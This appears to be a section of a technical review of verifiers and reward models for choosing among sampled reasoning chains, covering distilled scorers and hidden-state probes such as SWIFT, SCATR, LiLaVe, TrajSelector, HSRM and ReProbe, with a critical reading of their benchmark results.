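| Share used for training | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.4 | 42.6 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| 10% | 80.7 | 46.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 20% | 83.9 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| 50% | 88.2 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
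| 80% | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Full Weaver, for comparison | 93.4 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.9 |

With 80% of the data, the small model scores only about 2 points below Weaver. The paper describes this as keeping about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but that figure overstates the result, because a single unselected answer, at 68.4%, already reaches 78% of Weaver's accuracy. The small model keeps about 90% of Weaver's improvement over a single answer, which is still a very good result for a model with less than a hundredth of the generator's parameters.

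In the top rows of the table, however, a scorer trained on 5% of the data does no better than taking the first answer, and one trained on 10% is still slightly below majority voting. The small model evidently needs many examples of the same kind of question, with chains from the same generator, and someone has to run the large verifiers to score them. For MATH500, training on 80% of the data means using 400 questions with 100 chains each, which requires up to 1.3 million verifier scores. This is worthwhile for a company that answers millions of similar questions, but not for someone with a few hundred varied ones.

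### A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on hard problems

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) started from a larger pretrained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small two-layer network that outputs a score. This kind of verifier is called discriminative. A generative verifier writes a critique before giving its verdict, which takes far more compute.

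The training problems came from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from school exercises to olympiad questions. The researchers took 32,000 problems, removed any that closely resembled a test question, and collected one response to each from ten different reasoning models. They then dropped the problems that all ten models solved or all ten failed. This left 11,420 problems with about 114,000 responses, less than 1% of the number used to train EORM.

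The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the square of each score. The penalty keeps the scores centred near zero. The Bradley-Terry loss alone would not do this, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

This scorer reads only the clean solution that a reasoning model writes after its long thinking. Montgomery and colleagues also trained a version that read the thinking, but it was less accurate under every selection rule they tried. They attributed this to noise in the extra text. Leaving out the thinking also makes the input much shorter and allows the scorer to work with commercial services that don't show users the model's thinking.

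They tested the scorer on 32 candidates per problem from a 32-billion-parameter generator:

| Benchmark | Single answer | Best-of-32 with the scorer | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 79.1 | 83.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 60.8 | 66.6 |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1 | 64.1 | 67.0 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

The scorer clearly picks better than chance, but it loses to voting on all three mathematics sets. The paper's error margins, at most 0.6 points, cover only the random choice of 32 candidates from a stored pool. The AIME deficits of 4.3 and 5.8 points amount to one or two problems out of 30 each year, so losing on all three sets is better evidence against the scorer than the size of any one gap. Its lead on GPQA is too small to be meaningful.

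Still, the scores contain information that the vote lacks. Weighting each vote by its score raised accuracy on both AIME sets by about 2 points over plain voting.

Small models can also score individual steps. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) presents a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) for long chains of thought, including the thinking text that Montgomery and colleagues discard. One test uses PRM rankings to pick 1,000 examples for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model. Choosing among candidate solutions to one problem is a different task, because a ranking that favours well-written examples can produce good training data without separating a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

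### Small size or unfamiliar chains?

When a small model that reads the text chooses badly, it may be too small for the task, or it may have been trained on chains unlike the ones it is scoring. Jiang and colleagues isolated the second cause. For each of their five generators, they trained a version of EORM on chains from the other four only, keeping the model's size and the set of problems the same.

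| Generator | GSM8K: alone | Left out | Included | MATH: alone | Left out | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 76.0 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 38.5 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

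Leaving the generator's own chains out of the training data cut EORM's average gain from 29 points to 15 on GSM8K and from 23 to 9 on MATH. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the gain disappeared entirely. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, since roughly 12 million chains remained. On exam and contest problems from outside the training sets, EORM kept only about a quarter of its gain when the generator was also unfamiliar.

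The effect of a verifier's size is harder to isolate. The distilled Weaver scorer did 2 points worse than its much larger teachers when both the questions and the generator were familiar. In the Qwen team's comparison, the smaller Skywork PRM nearly matched the larger one. These results suggest that a small pretrained model performs almost as well as a larger one on familiar material.

This may not hold for contest problems. The generator that Montgomery and colleagues tested was one of the ten that supplied their training responses, so unfamiliar chains cannot explain why their scorer lost to voting. The scorer's size might explain it, since it has about a twentieth of the generator's parameters. But a larger scorer could also have lost, as most 7-billion-parameter PRMs in the Qwen comparison did. Settling the question would require training a small and a large scorer on the same chains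 and having both choose from the same candidates.

EORM may also have done poorly in Li and Zhu's tests because it apparently starts from random weights and has to learn both English and algebra from its training chains. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that outperformed it started as a trained mathematics model.

A ready-made text scorer can score chains from a commercial model's API, but the held-out experiment suggests it may add little. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, adding chains from the model being scored to the training set, sampled on problems with known answers, improved results by 14 points on average.

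## How can correctness be read from the generator's hidden states?

Three recent methods, SWIFT, SCATR and LiLaVe, train very simple scorers on the generator's hidden states instead of rereading the text. SWIFT and SCATR often choose better than reward models at least hundreds of times larger. It is much less clear whether any of the three beats majority voting when used for best-of-N.

### Signs of a linear signal

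The simplest probe is linear, meaning it scores a chain by a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. This works only if a flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates most correct chains from most incorrect ones.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested whether they do. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve MATH problems and then treated each of its layers separately:

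1. They averaged the layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a chain, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per chain.
2. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors differ most.
3. They separated correct from incorrect chains with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This finds the weighted sum of the 50 numbers that puts the two groups furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group.

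The second step was needed because LDA overfitted to chance patterns in the training data when applied to the full vectors. With the reduced vectors, the classifier classified about 80% of held-out examples correctly at every layer.

The model solves about half of the MATH problems on one try, so guessing would be right about half the time. But a classifier could reach 80% accuracy just by recognising how difficult each problem is. If the model solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a classifier that only recognises which half a problem belongs to will be right 80% of the time.

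A second result has the same ambiguity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses linear regression on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B to estimate the model's expected reward in reinforcement learning. The correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.81 and 0.83 at all 18 layers tested, from layer 1 to layer 35. The model has done very little processing by layer 1, so the similar score there suggests that the regression relies heavily on surface features, such as the problem's topic and wording.

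The signal is weaker in tests that control for the question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.80 for a probe on finished chains. Bulut points out that the scores of that paper's correct and incorrect chains differed within problems by only 0.13 standard deviations in one case. If the scores are normally distributed, this gap corresponds to a within-problem AUROC of about 0.54. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states alone predicted success across questions with an AUROC of 0.683, nearly the same as the 0.681 from token probabilities combined with simple features of the question. Hidden states also carried a signal within questions, but part of it may have reflected when the chain stated its final answer, which came later in the correct chain than in the incorrect one in 78% of the pairs.

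*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) also describes a method for computer programs, Linear Artificial Tomography, that removes difficulty before looking for the signal. It takes a passing and a failing program for the same problem, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and applies PCA to many such differences to find their main direction. The subtraction cancels what the two states have in common, including most of what they encode about the problem.

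### SWIFT: a gate and a reward for every token

Guo and colleagues built SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) on their linear result. It reads every layer at every token. For token t, it joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector h_t. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus the layer that first turns tokens into vectors, so h_t contains 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. SWIFT computes two weighted sums of them:

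$$a_t = w_g\cdot h_t + b_g, \qquad r_t = w_r\cdot h_t + b_r$$

The second sum, r_t, is the token's reward, which can be positive or negative. The first becomes a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_t}}$$

The score of the chain is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\max\left(\sum_t g_t,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because R is an average, a chain doesn't get a higher score just for being longer.

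For example, a chain of four tokens might have rewards of 1, −1, 2 and 4 and gates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The gates add up to 1, so R is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8. The function that produced the gates also turns R into a probability that the chain is correct, here 0.94. A plain average of the rewards would be 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

All the learned parameters are in the two weighted sums. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are 2 × 135,168 weights and two constants, about 270,000 parameters in total. For the other two generators in the study, the totals are about 180,000 and 300,000.

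Training uses the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary outcome reward model, applied to that probability. Nobody labels the tokens, so SWIFT has to discover which ones matter from the final answers alone. Differentiating the score shows how it can:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_t} = \frac{g_t}{\sum_s g_s}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial g_t} = \frac{r_t - R}{\sum_s g_s}$$

When a chain is correct, training raises R by raising the rewards of the chain's tokens, most strongly where the gate is open, and by opening the gate further at tokens whose reward is above R. When a chain is incorrect, training lowers R by lowering the tokens' rewards, again most strongly where the gate is open, and by opening the gate further at tokens whose reward is below R. Over many chains, the gates should therefore open at tokens whose rewards separate correct chains from incorrect ones.

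SWIFT's score is nonlinear because it multiplies the reward by the gate. Guo and colleagues call the method linear, but only its two sums are. Without the gate, R would be a linear function of the averaged hidden state, much like the classifier in their first experiment. In their tests on MATH, average accuracy was 54.8% without the gate and 57.5% with it. The gate helped for all three generators at every number of candidates.

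### How well SWIFT chooses

For each dataset and generator, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems with 8 chains each. They then tested it on 500 new problems from the same dataset. On MATH, they averaged over three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates. SWIFT's average was 57.5%, against 52.9% for the best of six ready-made reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork. (This is a general reward model, not one of the Skywork PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison.)

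| Generator | One answer | Skywork, 16 candidates | SWIFT, 16 candidates | Skywork, 64 candidates | SWIFT, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 48.4 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 52.4 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 9-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 candidates is unlikely to be chance, but the 1-point lead on Ministral could be. SWIFT also had the highest average on GSM8K (89.0%, against 85.4% for Skywork) and on a set of questions about what a piece of code does (71.7%, against 62.4%).

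These results call for caution because SWIFT trained on chains from the same generator and dataset it was tested on, while the ready-made reward models did not, and EORM's results showed how much familiar chains can help a scorer. But a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on SWIFT's training chains still averaged only 51.1% on MATH. More seriously, the results tables leave out majority voting. Some of the reward models were also weak baselines. Given 64 candidates from Ministral, one picked a correct answer for 47.0% of MATH problems, below the 51.0% accuracy of a single answer.

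Guo and colleagues compared the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss used for EORM, which they call DPO loss, with cross-entropy. The pairwise loss averaged 57.0% on MATH, against 57.5% for cross-entropy, a difference well within the noise. Because the pairwise loss ignores how hard each problem is, it could in theory produce better choices, but this comparison showed no visible benefit.

SWIFT also works with much less input. A version for Llama-3.1-8B that reads only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 has about 33,000 parameters. It averaged 74.5% over three datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version.

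Another version replaces the hidden state h_t with the token's logits. Guo and colleagues intended it for closed models that expose their logits, though they tested it on the same three open models. On MATH it averaged 52.8%, about the same as the best ready-made reward model and nearly 5 points below the full SWIFT. Some loss was to be expected, because the generator computes its logits by rescaling the last hidden state and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. A weighted sum of logits is therefore also a weighted sum of that rescaled state, so the logit version cannot use whatever the earlier layers add.

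The paper prints nine scored chains, which suggest where SWIFT finds its signal. One problem is about a 200 GB download at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the file, the computer restarts for 20 minutes and the download has to begin again. The right answer is 160 minutes, but the chain leaves out the restarted download and gets 100. The product of gate and reward is −10.6 at the token "100" and −18.7 at the marker that ends the chain, but close to zero for most of the working. In the other examples, the extreme values also tend to fall on numbers, on words such as "answer" and on the end marker. Nine examples are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest a scorer might need to read only the end of the chain.

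### SCATR: the last token alone

*SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) scores each chain from a single hidden state, taken from the penultimate layer at the last token. This state is a vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the generator. The scorer is a small neural network with two or three hidden layers and 2 to 7 million parameters. It reads far less than SWIFT but can fit more complex patterns, because it can learn curved boundaries as well as flat ones.

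The researchers call the labelled training chains a calibration set. It usually comes from a few hundred problems with 16 chains each. Often most of the chains are incorrect, or most are correct, so the loss weights the two groups to balance them. With y as the label and f as the score, it is

$$-\left[\,w\,y\log f + (1-y)\log(1-f)\,\right], \qquad w=\frac{\text{number of incorrect chains}}{\text{number of correct chains}}$$

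If 10 of 100 chains are correct, w is 9, and the 10 correct chains together count as much as the 90 incorrect ones. For a chain whose true chance of being correct is p, the score that minimises this loss is

$$f = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With w = 9, a chain with a 10% chance of being correct gets a score of 0.5. The score is no longer a probability, but it still rises with p, so in principle the weighting doesn't change the ranking or which chain best-of-N selects.

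Shyamal and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on another from the same field. This is a harder test than SWIFT's, where the training and test problems came from the same set. They used HumanEval, with 164 problems, and a 1,000-problem part of KodCode for coding, and MATH-500 and AIME for mathematics. The table gives the mean accuracy with 16 candidates, plus or minus one standard deviation over repeated runs. The confidence column gives the result for the best rule in each row based on the generator's token probabilities, and the PRM is the 1.5-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM.

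| Test set | Generator | SCATR | Best confidence rule | PRM | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-OSS-20B | 93.2 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.9 | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 93.9 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 90.0 ± 0.7 | 87.6 ± 0.7 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3-1.7B | 59.3 ± 8.1 | 56.1 ± 2.1 | 60.4 ± 4.3 | 87.4 |
| HumanEval | OLMo-2-7B | 35.0 ± 1.7 | 31.7 ± 1.1 | 32.9 ± 1.6 | 73.4 |
| KodCode | GPT-OSS-20B | 86.8 ± 0.7 | 83.8 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 4.0 | 94.5 |
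| KodCode | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.2 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 1.0 | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 93.7 |
| KodCode | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.1 ± 12.2 | 61.3 ± 11.6 | 64.5 ± 6.9 | 90.8 |
| KodCode | OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 ± 0.9 | 27.0 ± 0.2 | 29.3 ± 1.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS-20B | 89.8 ± 2.9 | 93.3 ± 0.0 | 92.2 ± 1.9 | 97.8 |
| AIME | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.4 ± 5.5 | 33.3 ± 3.3 | 37.8 ± 5.1 | 57.8 |
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 ± 3.1 | 52.2 ± 5.1 | 41.1 ± 8.4 | 68.9 |

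On code, SCATR beat the best confidence rule in all eight rows and the PRM in seven. A scorer is most useful on code because correct programs seldom have the same text, so majority voting doesn't apply. SCATR also roughly matched a scorer made by fine-tuning the generator itself, which takes much more compute, and it scores a chain in a fraction of a millisecond. But it still misses most of the possible gain for the weaker generators. OLMo-2-7B wrote at least one working program for 73% of the HumanEval problems, and SCATR found one for 35%.

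Most of the variation behind the large standard deviations for Qwen3-1.7B must come from the candidates, which the scorer and the confidence rule share. The confidence rule involves no training, yet on KodCode its standard deviation was almost as large as the scorer's (11.6 points against 12.2). The large deviations therefore don't mean that the scorer is unreliable. The differences between the methods on the same candidates would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

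On AIME, SCATR did worse than the confidence rule for two of the three generators. Each difference is about one problem in 30, which is weak evidence that SCATR is worse but contradicts the paper's claim of a consistent advantage. SCATR's largest gain, 9 points, came with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Oddly, that model's pass@16 is lower than that of Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model from the same family. Perhaps a length limit cut off many of the larger model's chains. Unfinished chains would be easy to recognise from the hidden state at the last token, so a scorer could gain a lot without judging any mathematics.

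Shyamal and colleagues also tested SCATR with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator and compared it with larger PRMs. On MATH-500, SCATR chose correctly for 80.4% of problems, against 79.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM and 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger PRM was clearly better, but it has more than a thousand times as many parameters as SCATR.

### LiLaVe: eighty hidden states and decision trees

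LiLaVe (Lightweight Latent Verifier) uses more of the generator's hidden states than SCATR and fewer than SWIFT. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) first tested which hidden states best predict correctness. They trained a separate classifier for each pairing of one of five layers with one of 64 token positions, half of them at the start of the chain and half at the end. The final tokens gave the best predictions, and no layer stood out. Even at the first few tokens, the classifiers did better than chance, most visibly on MATH. The generator has written almost nothing at that point, so these early predictions probably depend on information about the problem.

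Based on this evidence, they chose the last 16 tokens and five layers (the last, second-last, fourth-last, eighth-last and sixteenth-last), which gives 80 hidden states per chain. A single classifier scores each state separately, using its 4,096 numbers, its layer and its token position. The chain's score is the average of these 80 scores.

The classifier is XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, such as whether the 812th number is above 0.3, and outputs a score. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. LiLaVe uses 30 rounds of boosting.

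Piotrowski and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, XGBoost predicted correctness better than logistic regression, which is linear, and better than two small neural networks. The signal may still be linear. Logistic regression needs a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and can overfit, as LDA did for Guo and colleagues, while XGBoost's small trees use only some of the numbers. Piotrowski and colleagues also say they tuned the neural networks only lightly.

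For each benchmark, LiLaVe was trained on 1,000 problems, with five chains per problem sampled from Llama 3.1 8B at different temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks each token). The table gives pooled AUROCs. The reward model is the better of two 8-billion-parameter models, and its training data included more than 250,000 chains from another generator.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Generator rates its own confidence | Reward model |
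|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K problems rewritten) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe came close to the reward model or beat it on four of the five, which is impressive for 5,000 training chains. But these AUROCs mix easy and hard problems, and they depend heavily on temperature. On GSM8K, a version trained and tested on chains at temperature 0 had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.91 at temperature 1.1. High temperatures produce more chains that go wrong in obvious ways, so part of LiLaVe's success probably comes from spotting mistakes that any scorer could catch.

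Piotrowski and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that AUROC is directly related to how well best-of-N works. With up to 16 candidates, choosing the chain with the highest LiLaVe score was always less accurate than a vote weighted by the scores. As the number of candidates grew, it also became less accurate than plain majority voting. They suggest that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include wrong chains that the verifier scores highly. Differences in question difficulty may also have inflated the pooled AUROCs. They found better uses for the score, such as deciding whether one answer is enough or more should be sampled for a vote.

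### Does a more elaborate scorer choose better?

The three methods differ in almost every respect:

| | SWIFT | SCATR | LiLaVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | All | Last | Last 16 |
| Layers read | All | Penultimate | Five |
| Scorer | Two weighted sums | Small neural network | Decision trees |
| Training chains per scorer | 48,000 | About 2,600 (HumanEval) or 16,000 (KodCode) | 5,000 |

None of the papers compares its method with the other two on the same candidates. The best evidence on which differences matter comes from SCATR's ablations, which change one part of a method at a time.

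Shyamal and colleagues trained SCATR on each of seven layers, from 15% of the way through the generator to the penultimate layer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results differed by at most 1.2 points. For OLMo-2-7B on KodCode, the earliest layer gave 30.0%, while the last four gave 32.8% to 33.2%. For GPT-OSS-20B on KodCode, the early layers were slightly worse and much less consistent, with 84.6 ± 4.3% for the earliest and 86.8 ± 0.7% for the penultimate.

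This differs a little from the first experiments in this section, where the earliest layers did almost as well as the rest. Those experiments measured prediction over all problems together, while SCATR's measured the choice between candidates for one problem. Perhaps a few layers are enough to recognise a hard problem, but judging a particular solution takes more processing. In practice, any layer in the last 40% of the generator seems a safe choice.

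The team also replaced SCATR's scorer with five more complex ones. This table shows accuracy with 12 candidates, averaged over HumanEval and KodCode and over three generators. Qwen3-1.7B is left out because its results varied so much.

| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SCATR | 71.0 |
| A network for each layer, combined with learned weights | 71.1 |
| A network for each layer, keeping the one with the lowest validation loss | 70.6 |
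| A Transformer that reads the last token at every layer | 71.0 |
| A Transformer that reads the last ten tokens | 70.0 |
| A Transformer that reads selected code tokens, such as return statements | 69.5 |

None of the five versions was meaningfully better than SCATR, and the two that read more tokens were slightly worse. Most of that gap came from OLMo-2-7B, where the version that reads selected code tokens scored more than 3 points below SCATR on each test set.

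Reading more tokens helped in the SWIFT experiments, at least when the scorer could weight them, but the two findings are compatible. Guo and colleagues compared the gated average with a plain average, which weights every token equally. If the gate mainly picks out the final answer and the end marker, SWIFT may be learning to rely on the same part of the chain that SCATR reads by design. The paper doesn't test this by restricting SWIFT to the last token.

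The larger scorers might also do better with more training data, such as SWIFT's 48,000 chains. HumanEval provides only 164 problems for calibration, too few to train a Transformer well from scratch. For someone with a few hundred labelled problems, a small network on one late hidden state is the sensible starting point.

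## Does scoring a chain step by step help?

A scorer can read the hidden state at the end of each step in a chain of thought instead of only the final state. TrajSelector does this, and in its own tests it chose right answers more often than majority voting did. But the few experiments that compare using the states from every step with using only the last state found little difference.

### TrajSelector: a small language model that reads hidden states

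Yu and colleagues use a frozen reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, as the generator. TrajSelector scores only its thinking, not the solution that follows:

1. Software splits the thinking at its blank lines and treats each paragraph as a step.
2. For each step it keeps one vector, the generator's last-layer hidden state at the step's final token.
3. A linear layer converts each vector to the width that a second language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, accepts as input. This model reads the vectors in order, as it would normally read tokens.
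4. For each step, a small network on top of the second model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. The classes are right, wrong and "buffer", which is for steps that could be either. The probability of "right" is the step's score.
5. The chain's score is the mean of its step scores.

A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, but the second model receives only one vector per step, where each step is a paragraph. Yu and colleagues still often found more than 512 steps in a chain, so they could not use BERT, an older encoder with a limit of 512 tokens.

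Because TrajSelector takes the mean of the step scores, it can't reject a chain because of one bad step. Suppose one chain has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 four times. The first chain has the higher mean (0.70 to 0.60), but the second ranks higher if the lowest step score is used, as in *Math-Shepherd*. In a chain of 400 steps, lowering one step's score from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the mean by only 0.002. To reject a chain, TrajSelector has to give lower scores to many of its steps, and its training labels encourage this.

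### What the buffer class does

Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions from two public mathematics collections, then kept all the incorrect chains and an equal number of correct ones, 133,700 chains in total. They had no labels for individual steps, so they gave every step the label of its chain. Many of these step labels are wrong. An incorrect chain for the coat problem may begin with "call the original price x", which is a good step, and a correct chain may contain a false start that the model later abandons.

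The buffer class is meant to absorb this noise. Let the three probabilities for step t be $p^r_t$ (right), $p^w_t$ (wrong) and $p^b_t$ (buffer), let y be 1 for a correct chain and 0 for an incorrect one, and let T be the number of steps. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y\log(p^r_t+p^b_t)+(1-y)\log(p^w_t+p^b_t)\,\right]$$

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the loss is $-\log(1-p^w_t)$ for a step in a correct chain and $-\log(1-p^r_t)$ for a step in an incorrect chain. This penalizes the model for calling a step wrong in a correct chain or right in an incorrect one, but never for using the buffer.

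Suppose that "call the original price x" appears equally often in correct and incorrect chains. With only two classes, the model's best prediction is 50-50, which gives a loss of 0.69 every time. It could reduce that loss only by memorising which training chains were correct. With the buffer, it can assign all the probability to the buffer and have zero loss, so the step no longer affects training.

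But a model that puts every step in the buffer has a loss of exactly zero, and it also gives every chain a score of zero. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the buffer class, adds two safeguards against this. First, the loss for each step counts the buffer at random, with probability $p^b_t$, and otherwise gives the model credit only for "right" or "wrong". Second, the last step has no buffer and gets three times the weight, because it is the step most closely tied to the final answer.

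In a test, both safeguards helped find the first wrong step in a solution. With a fifth of the training data, the average F1 was 28.5 with neither safeguard, 34.3 with the random one and 49.1 with both. Most of the improvement came from concentrating on the end of the chain.

The loss printed in Yu and colleagues' paper has neither safeguard. Their scorer chose better than chance, so it can't have collapsed completely. This is probably because training lowers the probability of "right" most for steps typical of incorrect chains, and stopped before the buffer class dominated at every step. In their own comparison, the three-class loss led to better choices than ordinary two-class cross-entropy.

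Because each step has the label of its chain, a step's score is closer to a forecast of whether the chain will reach the right answer than to a judgment of the step itself. As with ordinary cross-entropy, a scorer can also lower the loss by recognising hard questions.

### A lead of 13 problems

Despite these doubts about its training, TrajSelector was good at selecting answers. Its main test was the 32-candidate comparison on competition mathematics described earlier, which has 260 problems in six sets. The baselines included seven ready-made reward models, most with about 7 billion parameters. The averages here weight the six sets equally.

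| Selection rule | Problems right, of 260 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 104 | 46.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, the weakest reward model | 105 | 44.7 |
| Majority voting | 124 | 54.2 |
| EurusPRM, the strongest reward model | 127 | 54.7 |
| TrajSelector | 137 | 58.8 |
| Pass@32 | 168 | 70.2 |

Three of these averages differ from the ones printed in the paper, which don't match its problem counts. The paper gives 46.67% for Math-Shepherd, 54.47% for EurusPRM and 71.83% for pass@32. The pass@32 figure is the correct average for 48 candidates, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row.

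TrajSelector closed about half of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector, while majority voting closed about a third. The paper doesn't report error bars or how often the two methods disagreed. If exactly one of them was right on 44 problems or fewer, a 95% interval for TrajSelector's lead of 13 problems would exclude zero. TrajSelector also led by 6 to 16 problems at the five other candidate counts tested, which ranged from 5 to 64. The tests all used the same 260 problems, so they are not independent, but a chance result in one set of samples is unlikely to explain the lead.

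The lead was smaller with other generators, at 7 problems with Qwen3-4B and 3 with Qwen3-14B (145 against 142). The paper prints an average of 67.86% for Qwen3-14B, which would be a lead of more than 7 points over voting, but the problem counts give 62.31%, a lead of about 2 points.

The comparison with the reward models favours TrajSelector because it was trained on Qwen3-8B's own chains. The generator also had to stop at 10,000 tokens in both training and testing, so TrajSelector, like SCATR, may have gained partly by avoiding unfinished chains. This would help it more against random choice than against voting, since chains without an answer don't count in a vote. The paper doesn't include a baseline that always picks the shortest chain, which would have shown how much of the gain came from avoiding unfinished chains.

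### HSRM: one score for the whole sequence

HSRM, the scorer of about 2 million parameters that Li and Zhu compared with EORM, uses similar input with a far smaller network. It takes the generator's last-layer hidden state at the end of each step, up to 100 states per chain, and reduces each one to 256 numbers. A two-layer Transformer encoder processes the sequence, and the scorer averages the encoder's outputs and converts the result into a single score. HSRM therefore uses information from individual steps but scores only the whole chain, so it needs no step labels.

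Li and Zhu train HSRM with the same pairwise loss as EORM, on 64 chains for each training problem. That loss did no better than cross-entropy for SWIFT, but for HSRM it raised within-problem AUROC from 0.687 to 0.718 on GSM8K and from 0.587 to 0.620 on MATH-500. Best-of-8 accuracy rose by 2.0 points on GSM8K but only 0.3 on MATH-500.

HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of 16 settings with Qwen3 generators, and beat it by 3 to 8 points in all six tests with Llama generators. Compared with a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team, HSRM was nearly level on GSM8K but behind on the three harder sets, most clearly on AIME. It had only 20 AIME problems to train on, so the lack of data may explain that result as much as the method does.

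HSRM's advantage over much simpler rules was small. Li and Zhu tried seven rules that need no training, such as choosing the shortest chain or the one with the highest total log-probability. The best rule in each setting came within 0.6 points of HSRM on average. Picking the best rule after seeing the results makes the simple rules look better than they are, but the margin is still narrow. The baselines don't include majority voting, so it is unclear whether HSRM would have beaten it.

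### ReProbe: labels for the steps themselves

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) labelled each step directly instead. They sampled about 32,000 chains for 10,800 problems and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mark each step as correct or incorrect, given the reference answer. Its labels matched human labels 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a second version, the model that wrote the chains labelled its own steps, which worked about as well and cost less.

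The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. It reads the hidden states from all layers at every token of a step, passes them through one Transformer layer, averages the results over the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. It seems to rely mostly on the ends of steps. When Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with an average, replacing the final token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps. This supports using the final token, as TrajSelector and HSRM do.

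ReProbe is good at finding incorrect steps, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores get an area roughly equal to the share of steps that are incorrect. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the version of ReProbe trained on the generator's own labels averaged 0.498 on three mathematics sets, compared with 0.129 for random scores and 0.514 for the best PRM of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It did better than all of the PRMs on planning and general-knowledge questions, which it hadn't trained on.

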